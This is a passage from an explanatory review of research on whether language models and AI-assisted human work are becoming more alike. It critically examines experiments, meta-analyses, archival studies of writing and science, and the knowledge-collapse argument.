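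Schaeffer and colleagues dispute much of this in their September 2026 reassessment. They had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to, and found no sizable second cluster. Among 2,150 of the original answers, 90% compared time to a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. In a fresh set from 15 newer models, 81% used a river and the rest were spread over many other comparisons. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so it made models look more repetitive than they usually are.

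This correction makes the answers about time look more alike than the original description did. If 81% of answers mention a river, two users chosen at random will both get one about 65% of the time. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated, but argue that models sometimes produce other metaphors, so a better request might bring them out.

Their objection to the similarity scores is stronger. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores with those for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, but almost any two answers to the same request would score higher than that. A stricter comparison uses pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, and a good share of those also score above 0.8. The pairs in the original study still passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains.

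Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight different models on average. If each model had its own style and ideas, all 50 should come from a single model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that if the models were interchangeable, the 50 answers would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to one than to 22, but nobody knows how many people the 50 most similar answers would come from if 25 different people answered the requests instead.

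Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human answers to the same requests, which limits their whole study. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a model that does so may be copying a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but didn't use the responses because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

Wenger and Kenett's study and the one-word census do include human comparisons, and in both, models' answers were more alike than people's. That conclusion still holds after the reassessment, at least for short tasks. It is still unclear how much less varied models' answers are than people's on the longer, messier requests that Jiang and colleagues collected.

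Jiang and colleagues also concluded that developers would need to change how they train models, after a sampling method called min-p failed to restore variety. In *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, Schaeffer (April 2026) called the similarity between models "real and important" but rejected this conclusion because researchers had never shown that min-p increases variety. Rewording a request does increase some measures of variety, so the argument that only new training methods can help fails.

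### Where the similarity begins

Preference training does not seem to be the main reason language models give similar answers. In August 2026, *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West) tested this with two families of models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Answers were already very similar after instruction tuning, before any preference training, and the later stages made them only a little more similar.

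Fortier and colleagues then instruction-tuned a small Llama base model themselves, using 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none about the topics they planned to test. Afterwards, one comparison was clearly the most common in the model's answers for four of the five test topics, although none of those comparisons appeared in the new training data. Adding one example of a comparison that was already the most common made it more common still, at 48% to 92% of answers. Adding one strange example usually had no effect. After training on a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river in 48% of its answers and never compared it to a sandwich.

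The researchers conclude that instruction tuning can reveal and amplify similarity but can't introduce it. Their own results don't fully support this, because the model learned an implausible metaphor for time when they repeated it five to seven times in the training data. Real training data contains far more examples than theirs and may well repeat some ideas that often.

The most direct evidence comes from base models, which have had no further training. When Fortier and colleagues gave one the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", it compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its answers compared time to a river. Two other base models mostly compared it to a thief. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Since different companies built these models, the likeliest source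 of the agreement is the human writing they all learned from, and a chatbot's helpful manner would be enough to bring out the clichés. Fortier and colleagues didn't examine that writing, however.

The one-word census partly supports the view that instruction tuning makes models' answers more similar. Parikh followed one open model, OLMo 3.1, through its training. The model gave the most popular answer among chatbots 23% of the time as a base model, 54% after instruction tuning and 57% at the end of training. Part of the increase came from the model learning to answer questions. The base model already ranked the popular answer above its main alternatives in 68% of categories, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

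The OLMo base model never produced "serendipity" in 199 attempts to pick a word. After instruction tuning it became the top answer, at 14%, and the two later stages of training cut it to 7% and then 2%. Neither change fits the simple explanation that training makes answers steadily more typical. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also reports mixed results. Depending on the model and the data, a model's output can be less varied or more varied than the texts it is meant to imitate, and tuning can correct either problem.

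The preference for typical text that Zhang and colleagues measured can still narrow a model's answers further, since in their formula it sharpens whatever distribution the model already has. But it isn't the main cause in the open models in these studies, because most of the narrowing came earlier. The balance may be different for commercial models, whose developers publish less about their training.

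Even when similar answers originate in human writing, later training can greatly change how much variety users see. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, built its v3-0324 and v3.2 models from the same base model. In Parikh's census, v3-0324 gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while v3.2 did so in only 7.

### From similar answers to similar work

In all these studies, the researchers only collected answers from models. Wenger and Kenett warn that people who use chatbots may converge on a limited set of ideas, but nobody in their study used a chatbot to make anything.

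The study also gave every model the same request. A real café owner might mention that her café is in an old fire station, that her grandmother was Portuguese and that she hates puns. Each detail changes the probabilities, so she and another owner would no longer draw from the same distribution. Someone who types only "café name ideas" has much less protection against getting the same suggestions as other people.

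Users can also reject a model's suggestion, which makes them less likely to end up with the same one. In the example with three café names, two users had a 64% chance of getting the same name. If each user independently has a 50% chance of keeping it, the chance that both keep the same AI name falls to 0.64 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 16%. Many cafés shared names such as The Coffee House before chatbots existed, so whether this counts as narrowing depends on how often the two owners would have chosen the same name without AI.

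A suggestion can still influence someone who rejects it. Two café owners who both see "Bean There" and dislike it may each go on to think of other coffee puns. Their cafés would then have more similar names than otherwise, even though neither owner used anything the chatbot wrote. Measuring this effect takes experiments that compare the finished work of people who had AI help with that of people who didn't.

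## Whether AI-assisted work becomes more alike across people

The best-known experiment of this kind is Doshi and Hauser's (2024) short-story study, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, which Liu and Shu later reanalysed. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story for readers aged about 15 to 24. They randomly assigned each story's topic, which was an adventure on the open seas, in the jungle or on another planet.

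Doshi and Hauser also split the writers into three groups at random. One group of 95 worked alone, a second group of 100 could click a button for one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and the remaining 98 could ask for up to five. Writers couldn't word the request themselves or copy and paste the ideas, but they could retype them. Almost nine in ten of those with the button used it. Doshi and Hauser compared whole groups, including the people who ignored the button, because people who choose help may differ from people who don't.

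Another 600 people then rated six stories each on nine-point scales, without knowing that some writers had access to AI. The novelty score averaged ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. Doshi and Hauser defined a useful story as one that was appropriate for the audience, feasible to develop into a book and likely to find a publisher.

| Change compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
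|---|---|---|
| Novelty (nine-point scale) | +0.21 (5.4%) | +0.31 (8.1%) |
| Usefulness (nine-point scale) | +0.19 (3.7%) | +0.45 (9.0%) |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (cosine × 100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

Readers also found the stories from the five-idea group better written and more enjoyable, though no funnier. The writers' ratings of their own stories hardly differed between groups.

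The least creative writers gained the most from AI ideas. Before starting, everyone listed ten unrelated words as a rough test of creativity. With up to five AI ideas, low scorers wrote stories that were rated about 11% higher for both novelty and usefulness, level with those of high scorers. High scorers wrote well-rated stories with or without AI, and Doshi and Hauser found no sign that AI ideas improved the best stories.

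Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of all the other stories in its group. Among people who wrote alone, the scores spanned 8.10 points. The reported increases of 10.7% and 8.9% are the rises of 0.87 and 0.72 points divided by that range, so they don't mean that the stories became 10.7% or 8.9% more similar. On the usual cosine scale, both increases were less than 0.01. The percentages also depend heavily on the highest and lowest scores, since one very strange story would have widened the range and made the same increase look smaller.

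The AI ideas clearly influenced the stories. Stories by writers who asked for an idea were about 5% more similar to that idea than unassisted stories were to a random AI idea on the same topic. Offering five ideas instead of one did little to restore variety, perhaps because all five came from the same request to the same model.

### A good choice for each writer

Doshi and Hauser compare this result to a social dilemma, in which each person gains from a choice that leaves the group worse off if everyone makes it, as in overfishing. A writer who refuses AI help gives up better ratings, but one person's refusal does almost nothing for the variety of stories. If every writer uses AI for this reason, readers get stories that are better on average but less varied.

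The experiment shows the gain and the narrowing, but not that they create a dilemma. Each reader saw only six stories and so had little chance to tire of a familiar plot. If most published stories started from AI ideas, readers might find them less novel, and writers would then have a reason to look for ideas elsewhere. The group is worse off only if the lost variety matters more than the higher average quality. A magazine that needs twenty decent stories might be happy with the exchange. A publisher looking for one extraordinary book has more to lose, because a varied set of ideas is more likely to include outliers, as Doshi, Hauser and two colleagues argue in *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East).

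The loss also depends on how many people use AI. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, give a formula for it. If a share x of people use the same AI and the rest work alone, the average difference between two people's work is

D(x) = (1 − x)² D_alone + x² D_AI + 2x(1 − x) D_between

D_alone is the average difference between two unassisted works, D_AI is the average difference between two assisted works, and D_between is the average difference between an unassisted work and an assisted one. The other factors are the chances of picking each kind of pair.

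Suppose unassisted works differ by 0.60 on average, assisted works by 0.40, and an assisted work differs from an unassisted one by 0.65.

| Share of people using AI | Group diversity |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.600 |
| 25% | 0.606 |
| 50% | 0.575 |
| 75% | 0.506 |
| 100% | 0.400 |

In this made-up case, the first users add a little variety because their work differs from everyone else's. Most of the loss comes later, when most other works are also assisted. Diversity rises at first only if D_between is larger than D_alone; otherwise, it falls or stays level from the start. An experiment that compares a group without AI to a group in which everyone has it measures only the first and last rows of such a table.

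Nguyen and colleagues collected short stories and scientific hypotheses, 50 per task from each way of working. The AI was Qwen3-235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One task asked why the stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. Answers from people working alone included an artist erasing an illusion, a huge cloud passing in front of the galaxy, and aliens feeding on the stars' energy. Three of the AI's answers were a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of organisms resembling dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

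Diversity generally fell as the share of AI users rose. It fell fastest when users copied the AI's answer, and less when they edited an AI draft or wrote a draft for the AI to finish. Quality generally improved as more people used AI, so both sides of Doshi and Hauser's dilemma appeared with a newer model. But Nguyen and colleagues calculated the results for mixed populations by combining groups that had worked separately, whereas real writers might see what others are publishing and deliberately do something else.

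### Copied words and borrowed ideas

AI can make people's work more alike because people keep its words, or because its ideas change what they write themselves. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) recorded every keystroke, which let them partly separate these two effects. They hired 38 freelance writers to produce 300 essays of about 300 words on topics such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT. GPT-3 was a base model, whereas OpenAI had trained InstructGPT further with human feedback. When using a model, writers could request five possible continuations, then accept, edit or reject them.

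With either model, writers accepted roughly 70% of suggestions, and about a third of the text came from the model. Padmakumar and He had another model summarise each essay's main points, and measured how much the wording of these summaries overlapped. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.154 for essays written alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. The InstructGPT figure is about 8% higher than the figure for essays written alone. The smaller increase with GPT-3 could be due to chance, although that doesn't prove that base models have no effect.

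The five continuations in InstructGPT's menu were more alike than those in GPT-3's, with an average overlap of 0.20 compared with 0.11. The text that people wrote themselves repeated phrases in much the same pattern with or without help, and their own points were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3. The essays seem to have converged mainly because people accepted similar suggestions.

This doesn't show that preference training caused the problem, because InstructGPT had first learned from example answers. In the open models that Fortier and colleagues studied, that earlier stage accounted for most of the narrowing.

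The writers in Doshi and Hauser's study couldn't paste anything, yet their stories still moved closer to the AI's ideas. Timing may explain the difference, because a story idea comes before the writer has a plot, whereas a suggested continuation comes partway through an essay, when the writer may already have planned the argument.

When people list many ideas, their lists can also become more similar to each other without the individual lists becoming narrower. *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by musician Brian Eno and artist Peter Schmidt with instructions such as "Turn it upside down". The analysis included 33 people, who each spent eight minutes on each of four questions, two with ChatGPT and two with the cards. For example, they suggested ways to make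 a stuffed toy more fun or imagined what would happen if gravity became very weak.

People's ideas were closer to the group's average idea with ChatGPT (a distance of 0.24) than with the cards (0.28). But the ideas on each person's own list differed from each other about as much with either tool. People also had 15% more ideas with ChatGPT, and their ideas covered 27% more categories.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT homogenises ideas by suggesting similar things to different people, not by causing fixation. The first part is plausible, but their evidence against fixation is weak. With only 33 participants, they could easily have missed a modest effect, and a varied list from ChatGPT could hide that someone had stopped searching for ideas. The finding that ideas were more alike across ChatGPT users is also only just statistically significant (p = 0.038), and people had about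 as many unique ideas with ChatGPT as with the cards. Nobody worked without a tool, so the difference may have arisen because the cards made ideas more varied than usual.

*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* reports a more dramatic result. Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung in which people each came up with one idea, such as a gift or a new use for a household item, with or without ChatGPT. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users overlapped with others. Everyone in the group without AI came up with a unique toy, Penn Today reports. The Mack Institute, where two of the three researchers work, presents this task as a striking example, so it probably isn't typical. But it shows that convergence can be plain enough to see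 without comparing embeddings.

If AI makes people's work more alike by supplying ideas, using it for other tasks should reduce variety less. An experiment modelled on the *New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest, reported by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, tested this. Captions were less varied when AI helped to generate them. When people wrote the captions and AI only helped to choose among them, the captions were about as varied as those by people working without AI.

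Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, found that having a person do even one stage of the work can make AI-written stories more varied. Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Readers rated all-AI stories as more creative than all-human ones, but the all-AI stories were less varied. Having a person write only the plan increased variety without lowering the creativity ratings, and the added variety lasted through the later AI stages. Having people do only the revisions also increased variety but lowered the ratings.

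### What the pooled results mean

Two meta-analyses found that AI use makes people's work more alike, but the estimated effect is more than twice as large in one as in the other. The larger review, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026), covers 61 effects from 19 studies. Because many of the effects come from the same study, they used a model that separates differences within studies from differences between them. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334.

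The number d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose each person gets a score for how closely their work resembles everyone else's in the same group. With d = 0.334, people with AI score about a third of a standard deviation higher on average. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, about 63% of people with AI score above the average person without it, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. A randomly chosen person with AI scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it about 59% of the time. The value of d doesn't measure the percentage increase in similarity or the share of ideas lost.

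De Rooij and Biskjaer describe the effect as subtle in single cases but important when very many people use similar systems. This is reasonable, because the chance that somebody else has your idea rises with the number of people, even if the average similarity between two people stays the same. Suppose AI raises the chance that any two people have the same idea from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. In a class of 30, the chance that someone shares your idea rises from about 3% to 6%. Among 1,000 people, it rises from 63% to 86%.

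The effect was strongest when people generated ideas under constraints. Dolan (2026) explains in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that typical tasks were proposing ways to improve public transport, which is constrained, and listing creative uses for a paperclip, which is much more open. Dolan suggests that people rely more on predictable AI suggestions when they have a specific problem to solve. Another possible explanation is that a specific problem has fewer sensible solutions, so the AI suggests the same ones to everybody.

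Some experiments find no convergence. Kumar and colleagues found no loss of group diversity while people were using AI, and in an experiment with more than 800 people, seeing many AI ideas made the group's ideas more varied.

The other meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), covers 28 studies and 8,214 participants. In it, people with AI produced somewhat more creative work than people without it (g = 0.27), but much less diverse work (g = −0.86). Hedges' g is d with a small correction for sample size. Most of the 28 studies didn't measure diversity, so the second figure is based on six effects from four studies, with 1,017 participants.

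| | de Rooij and Biskjaer | Holzner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies behind the diversity estimate | 19 | 4 |
| Effects | 61 | 6 |
| Size of the effect | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| Chance that a random AI user scores as more similar than a random non-user | 59% | 73% |

Holzner and colleagues' six effects vary far more than chance would explain. The plausible range for their average runs from 0.40 to 1.33, and removing one outlier lowers the estimate from 0.86 to 0.66. Each effect has roughly the same weight, so a study with 59 people counts about as much as one with 310.

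*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, the 59-person study, probably shouldn't be included. It appears to compare people's stories with stories that 60 models wrote on their own. Models' own answers tend to be much more alike than people's, so including the study could make AI assistance look worse than it is.

De Rooij and Biskjaer also included a wider range of work, such as visual art and open-ended listing tasks, and their search ran almost a year longer. Different ways of calculating d could widen the gap further. Suppose AI raises average similarity by 0.02. If individual pairs of texts have a standard deviation of 0.10, d is 0.2. But if researchers first average each person's similarity to everyone else, much of the random variation cancels out. The standard deviation might then be 0.04, and d would be 0.5 for the same texts.

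The estimate of 0.33 is the better guide because it is based on many more studies. But it is an average across very different tasks and tools, so it can't predict what will happen in a particular classroom or company.

### How far the experiments can be trusted

Participants in these experiments all answer one of a few set questions, which makes AI unusually likely to make their work more alike. If researchers also show everyone the same prepared list of AI ideas, some of the similarity comes from the experiment's design. Doshi and Hauser avoided this by generating new ideas each time a participant clicked, but participants couldn't write their own requests, as real users can.

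People may not bother to write their own prompts, however. When Anderson and colleagues let them do so, 86% pasted in the question they had been given, though most then followed up with more context, further questions or requests for more ideas. Neither the number of prompts nor the use of more creative ones was clearly linked to how similar people's ideas were, but the study was too small to rule out a link.

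Short tasks could also exaggerate the effect. A three-sentence idea can supply most of the plot of an eight-sentence story but very little of what goes into a novel. Doshi and Hauser suggest that the effect might be weaker for longer stories.

Paid participants, unlike novelists, have little reason to care whether a stranger writes the same story. Jo and Raghavan found that rewards affect how people use AI, and that people who stuck closely to AI drafts wrote less diverse stories. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) points out that most studies also treat users as a single group. Little is known about whether groups of people with very different backgrounds lose as much variety as the typical online sample.

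The studies also used old models. Anderson and colleagues used 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, and Padmakumar and He used models released before ChatGPT. Three of the four studies behind Holzner and colleagues' diversity estimate used GPT-4. Parikh's census shows that recent models still tend to give the same one-word answers, but that isn't a measure of how much people's work converges when they use those models.

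Similarity scores also cause a statistical problem. A hundred stories form 4,950 pairs, but they still come from only a hundred people, and one very strange story affects 99 of the pairs. Treating the pairs as independent makes the result look much more certain than it is. Giving each text one score, its average similarity to the others, is better but doesn't entirely solve the problem. Suppose the similarity between texts i and j is

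s_ij = μ + a_i + a_j + e_ij

where μ is the overall average, a_i is how typical text i is, and e_ij is whatever remains. A very typical text raises its own score by a_i. It also raises everyone else's score slightly, and these small increases add up to another a_i. An ordinary t-test allows for only the first of these, so the true margin of error can be about twice the reported one.

Padmakumar and He used ordinary t-tests on scores of this kind, so their result for average similarity is less certain than it looks. For the share of distinct points in each set of essays, they used a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels at random to measure how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed. Essays written with InstructGPT still had a significantly smaller share of distinct points.

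Doshi and Hauser's method largely avoids the doubling because it measures each story's angle to the average story, which divides out one of the two contributions. Their result is more sensitive to how the embeddings are corrected, since Liu and Shu were able to reverse it with a different choice of correction.

*Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) avoids several of these limits, because people who start petitions have their own causes and a reason to care about the result. The study compared how petitions changed where users had an AI writing tool with how they changed where users didn't. The tool raised the average cosine similarity between petitions by 0.056, or 23% of the earlier average of 0.240. AI can therefore make writing more alike even when people aren't answering a researcher's question for money. But petitions about different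 causes could score as more similar because the tool gave them the same structure and polished style, so the increase doesn't show that people campaigned for a narrower range of causes.

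## Similarity in published writing and research

If AI also makes people's work more alike outside experiments, published writing should have become less varied since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers can check this in archives of stories, news articles and scientific papers. These archives contain far more text than any experiment, and people wrote it for their own reasons. But nobody assigned those people to use AI or go without it, so comparing their writing from before and after the release can show that it changed, but not whether AI was the cause. The writing on a website might also change because the site attracted new users or changed its rules.

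### Writing style after ChatGPT

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues at the University of Southern California analysed more than 880,000 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. To track changes over time, they collected three sets of texts going back to 2018: stories from a Reddit creative writing forum, local news from the American site Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers.

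They estimated AI use with a detector called Binoculars, which flags text whose wording a language model can predict unusually well. In earlier tests, it caught more than 95% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human ones. Nobody has tested it thoroughly on texts that people and AI wrote together.

To compare style, they used five measures of complexity, including how often words repeat and how far apart grammatically linked words are. Each month, they calculated how much the texts varied on these measures. Variation would be high if some writers used long, complex sentences and a rich vocabulary while others wrote simply, and low if everyone wrote at about the same level.

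| Source | Texts | Variation before ChatGPT | Sudden change at release | Variation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | 318,490 | No clear trend | None clear | Falling |
| Patch news | 379,583 | Rising slightly | Large drop | Falling |
| Computer science abstracts | 80,238 | Falling | None clear | Falling nearly three times as fast |

Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reported that the diversity of writing styles dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release. But only Patch had a sudden drop, and it's unlikely that so many local reporters started using ChatGPT at once. Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of AI text in earlier months helped predict how much styles varied later. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories but not for Patch, so something else may have changed there.

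The slower decline is better evidence, because it appears in all three sources and the analysis allows for trends that began before ChatGPT. The link to AI use on Reddit is less secure than it looks. The test used data from up to 20 months back, so it estimated 41 coefficients from about 62 months of data, and ChatGPT existed for only the last 24 of those months.

### Why style is weaker evidence than ideas

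To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers also ran an experiment in which three language models rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, with instructions such as "Rephrase the following text". The rewritten texts typically varied 21% to 50% less in complexity than the originals. There were exceptions. For example, the variation rose when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts, though this could be due to chance.

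The rewrites mostly kept the original meaning. Across all the texts, 87% of rewrites had an embedding similarity above 0.95 with the original. Some embedding models give high scores even to unrelated texts, so these scores alone wouldn't be convincing, but four team members also compared 20 pairs of Reddit texts and rated nearly all very similar in meaning.

This finding comes from the rewriting experiment, where the models started from finished texts. Sourati and colleagues didn't measure whether the plots on Reddit or the research ideas in the abstracts became more alike after 2022.

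A writer who chooses a plot and then asks a chatbot to polish the prose has done most of the creative search before using AI. A writer who takes a plot from a chatbot and retells it in their own voice has searched less, but a measure of style would not detect this. Ideas and wording are harder to separate in poetry, where finding the words is a large part of the search.

Other research found that AI can also change the content of writing. According to NBC News's *AI is changing the style and substance of human writing, study finds*, people who relied heavily on AI gave answers that differed significantly in meaning from those of people who used it less or not at all. The study it covers, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, also found that AI revisions made essays more alike and differed greatly from the edits people would have made. How much of the writer's meaning survives probably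 depends on whether they ask for a light edit or let the AI write the argument.

A person's style also carries information about them. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to guess the age group of members of the US Congress from their speeches. After AI had rewritten the speeches, the classifiers did only slightly better than chance.

### Favourite words in 34 languages

AI could also be changing the words journalists use, which are easier to trace than style as a whole. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) began by identifying the words a model overuses. He took up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, gave GPT-4.1-mini the first half of each, and compared its endings with the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with similar meanings were among the words the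 model overused in 24 of the 34 languages.

Juzek then counted each language's 20 most overused words in news from 2023 and 2024. On average, they were 15.1% more common than in 2020 and 2021, while comparison words that the model and people used equally often were 4.5% less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, with changes ranging from an 89% rise in Romanian to a 33% fall in Persian. When Juzek counted the top 50 words instead, the average increase was 9.9%.

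The comparison words make this stronger than a simple before-and-after count, because they show that news vocabulary in general didn't shift in the same way. But the archive stores shuffled sentences without their sources, so Juzek couldn't check whether the mix of news sites had changed. Business and technology sites probably use "innovative" more than sports pages do, so adding more of them would raise the count even if no journalist used a chatbot. In the ten languages with longer records, some of the words were also slowly becoming more common before ChatGPT.

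Even if AI caused the whole increase, that would be poor evidence that people are searching less widely. A reporter who writes "emphasized" instead of "said" may have interviewed the same people and found the same story. Juzek also warns that the results don't show that languages are becoming more similar overall.

### Suggestions that pull towards one culture

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a randomised experiment that tested cause and effect directly. The participants were 60 people who had always lived in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States. They wrote short texts in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they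 typed.

With AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indians' and Americans' texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Texts also became more alike within each country, so part of the increase may be a general effect of using the same AI. The researchers also compared each group's assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. Indians' texts moved 0.22 standard deviations towards the Americans' unassisted style, and Americans' texts moved 0.12 towards the Indians'.

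A Western bias in the suggestions could explain that difference, but so could the Indians' greater use of them. About 53% of the Indians' text came from the AI, compared with 42% of the Americans', and people who take more of the AI's words will usually see their writing change more. The analysis also treats pairs of texts as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

One Indian participant who wrote about biryani without AI described preparing it in the Malabar style with nutmeg and serving it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. Another, who had AI suggestions, praised its "rich flavors and spices", which could describe almost any restaurant's biryani. Unassisted texts about the festival of Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while assisted ones tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

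There is less evidence that the suggestions changed which foods or festivals people chose. The first food suggested was always pizza or sushi. Three of the 36 Indians with AI chose sushi and none of the 24 without it did, which could easily be chance. The first festival suggested was always Christmas, and about one in seven Indians with AI chose it, compared with one in eight without.

Grammar correction doesn't seem to explain the convergence, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups. The accuracy of a classifier trained to tell Indian from American emails also fell from 83% to 60%, even though the emails were requests for leave, which contain few obvious cultural references. Because participants were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to conclude that the suggestions caused these changes. The experiment doesn't show how much published writing has changed,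 because its participants were paid and wrote texts of 50 words or more. People writing for publication might reject more suggestions or give the model more background. GPT-4o did offer Indian suggestions once the text already typed had an Indian context.

### AI tools and the range of scientific topics

Ideas matter more than style in research, and the largest study of similarity in research is about topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in six natural sciences. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI, and it found 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.

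Researchers compared the range of topics by turning papers into vectors and measuring how wide an area random batches covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less area than batches of other papers, and their range was narrower in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 smaller fields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other, which may mean that researchers gathered around one result without building on each other's work.

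Yet most of this evidence comes from older machine learning, such as programs that classify images or find patterns in measurements, rather than from chatbots. These programs don't supply ideas, so a biologist using one still chooses the question. But they make some questions much easier to answer than others, especially where data is plentiful, and Hao and colleagues found that data availability was a major factor in where scientists used AI. They compare this to searching under a lamp post. Results from the chatbot era are similar so far, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary.

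The incentives resemble those in the short-story experiment, where each writer gained from AI while the stories became more alike. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. However, ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to adopt AI, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

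The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers and doesn't measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. AI papers may cluster partly because they describe similar methods. A new cluster of papers doesn't remove any existing topics, so it narrows science only if the authors would otherwise have studied more varied questions, which the study couldn't determine.

### The knowledge-collapse argument

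Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, argues that a small loss of variety could grow if people and AI models keep learning from each other. Language models tend to give answers near the centre of what people have written. If people come to rely on those answers and publish work based on them, later readers and models will learn from that work and give even narrower answers.

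The central answer can be reasonable but incomplete. The Decoder reports an example from Peterson in which someone asks what causes inflation and the AI answers "monetary policy". Anyone who stops there won't see the other explanations.

A simple calculation shows how quickly such a loop could narrow views. Suppose views on a question follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each generation sees only the middle 68% of views and passes on a new bell curve with the same spread as the views it saw. The standard deviation falls to 0.54 after one generation, 0.29 after two and 0.16 after three. This narrowing is much more severe than anything researchers have measured, but it shows why the argument worries people even when each step looks harmless.

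The argument holds only if people rely on central answers and don't look much further. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) offers some support for the first condition, reporting that chatbots' information was at least 18.7% less varied than Google's. But people can look elsewhere, and some have good reason to, such as a novelist, who gains little from a plot that everyone else has. Peterson's simulation allows for this by letting people pay for less common knowledge when they expect to benefit. But they consider only their own benefit, even though what they find also adds to public knowledge. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds that similar answers aren't a problem in themselves but become one when chatbots are so much easier to use than libraries and other sources that people stop using the alternatives.

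People must also publish what they get from AI. More than a third of web pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI authorship, according to Pew figures reported in The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026). But signs of AI wording don't reveal where the ideas came from. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a journalist who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article without help. No detector would flag that article. The same paper points out that journalists who all read Google's top results can also end up with the same list. AI makes the problem worse mainly by making such articles much cheaper to produce.

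Finally, for creativity to narrow, the published work has to replace other sources for the people and models that learn from it. People seem to pick up AI's vocabulary. Axios reports that researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed 740,249 hours of recordings and found words such as "delve" and "meticulous" becoming more common in everyday conversation. But learning a new word doesn't make someone forget the words they already know. Peterson's simulation builds public knowledge from the 100 most recent contributions, so older ones drop out. Real libraries keep old books, but those books do little to broaden people's thinking if nobody reads them.

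Researchers have shown that repeatedly training models on AI output can make rare cases disappear, an effect called model collapse. Mixing in human writing may prevent it, and *The internet is full of AI slop* (Caswell, 2026) reports research in which even small amounts helped. In the bell-curve example, if a tenth of the views each generation sees come from the full original range, the standard deviation settles at about 0.37 instead of shrinking towards zero. So human writing can stop a collapse without restoring all the lost variety.

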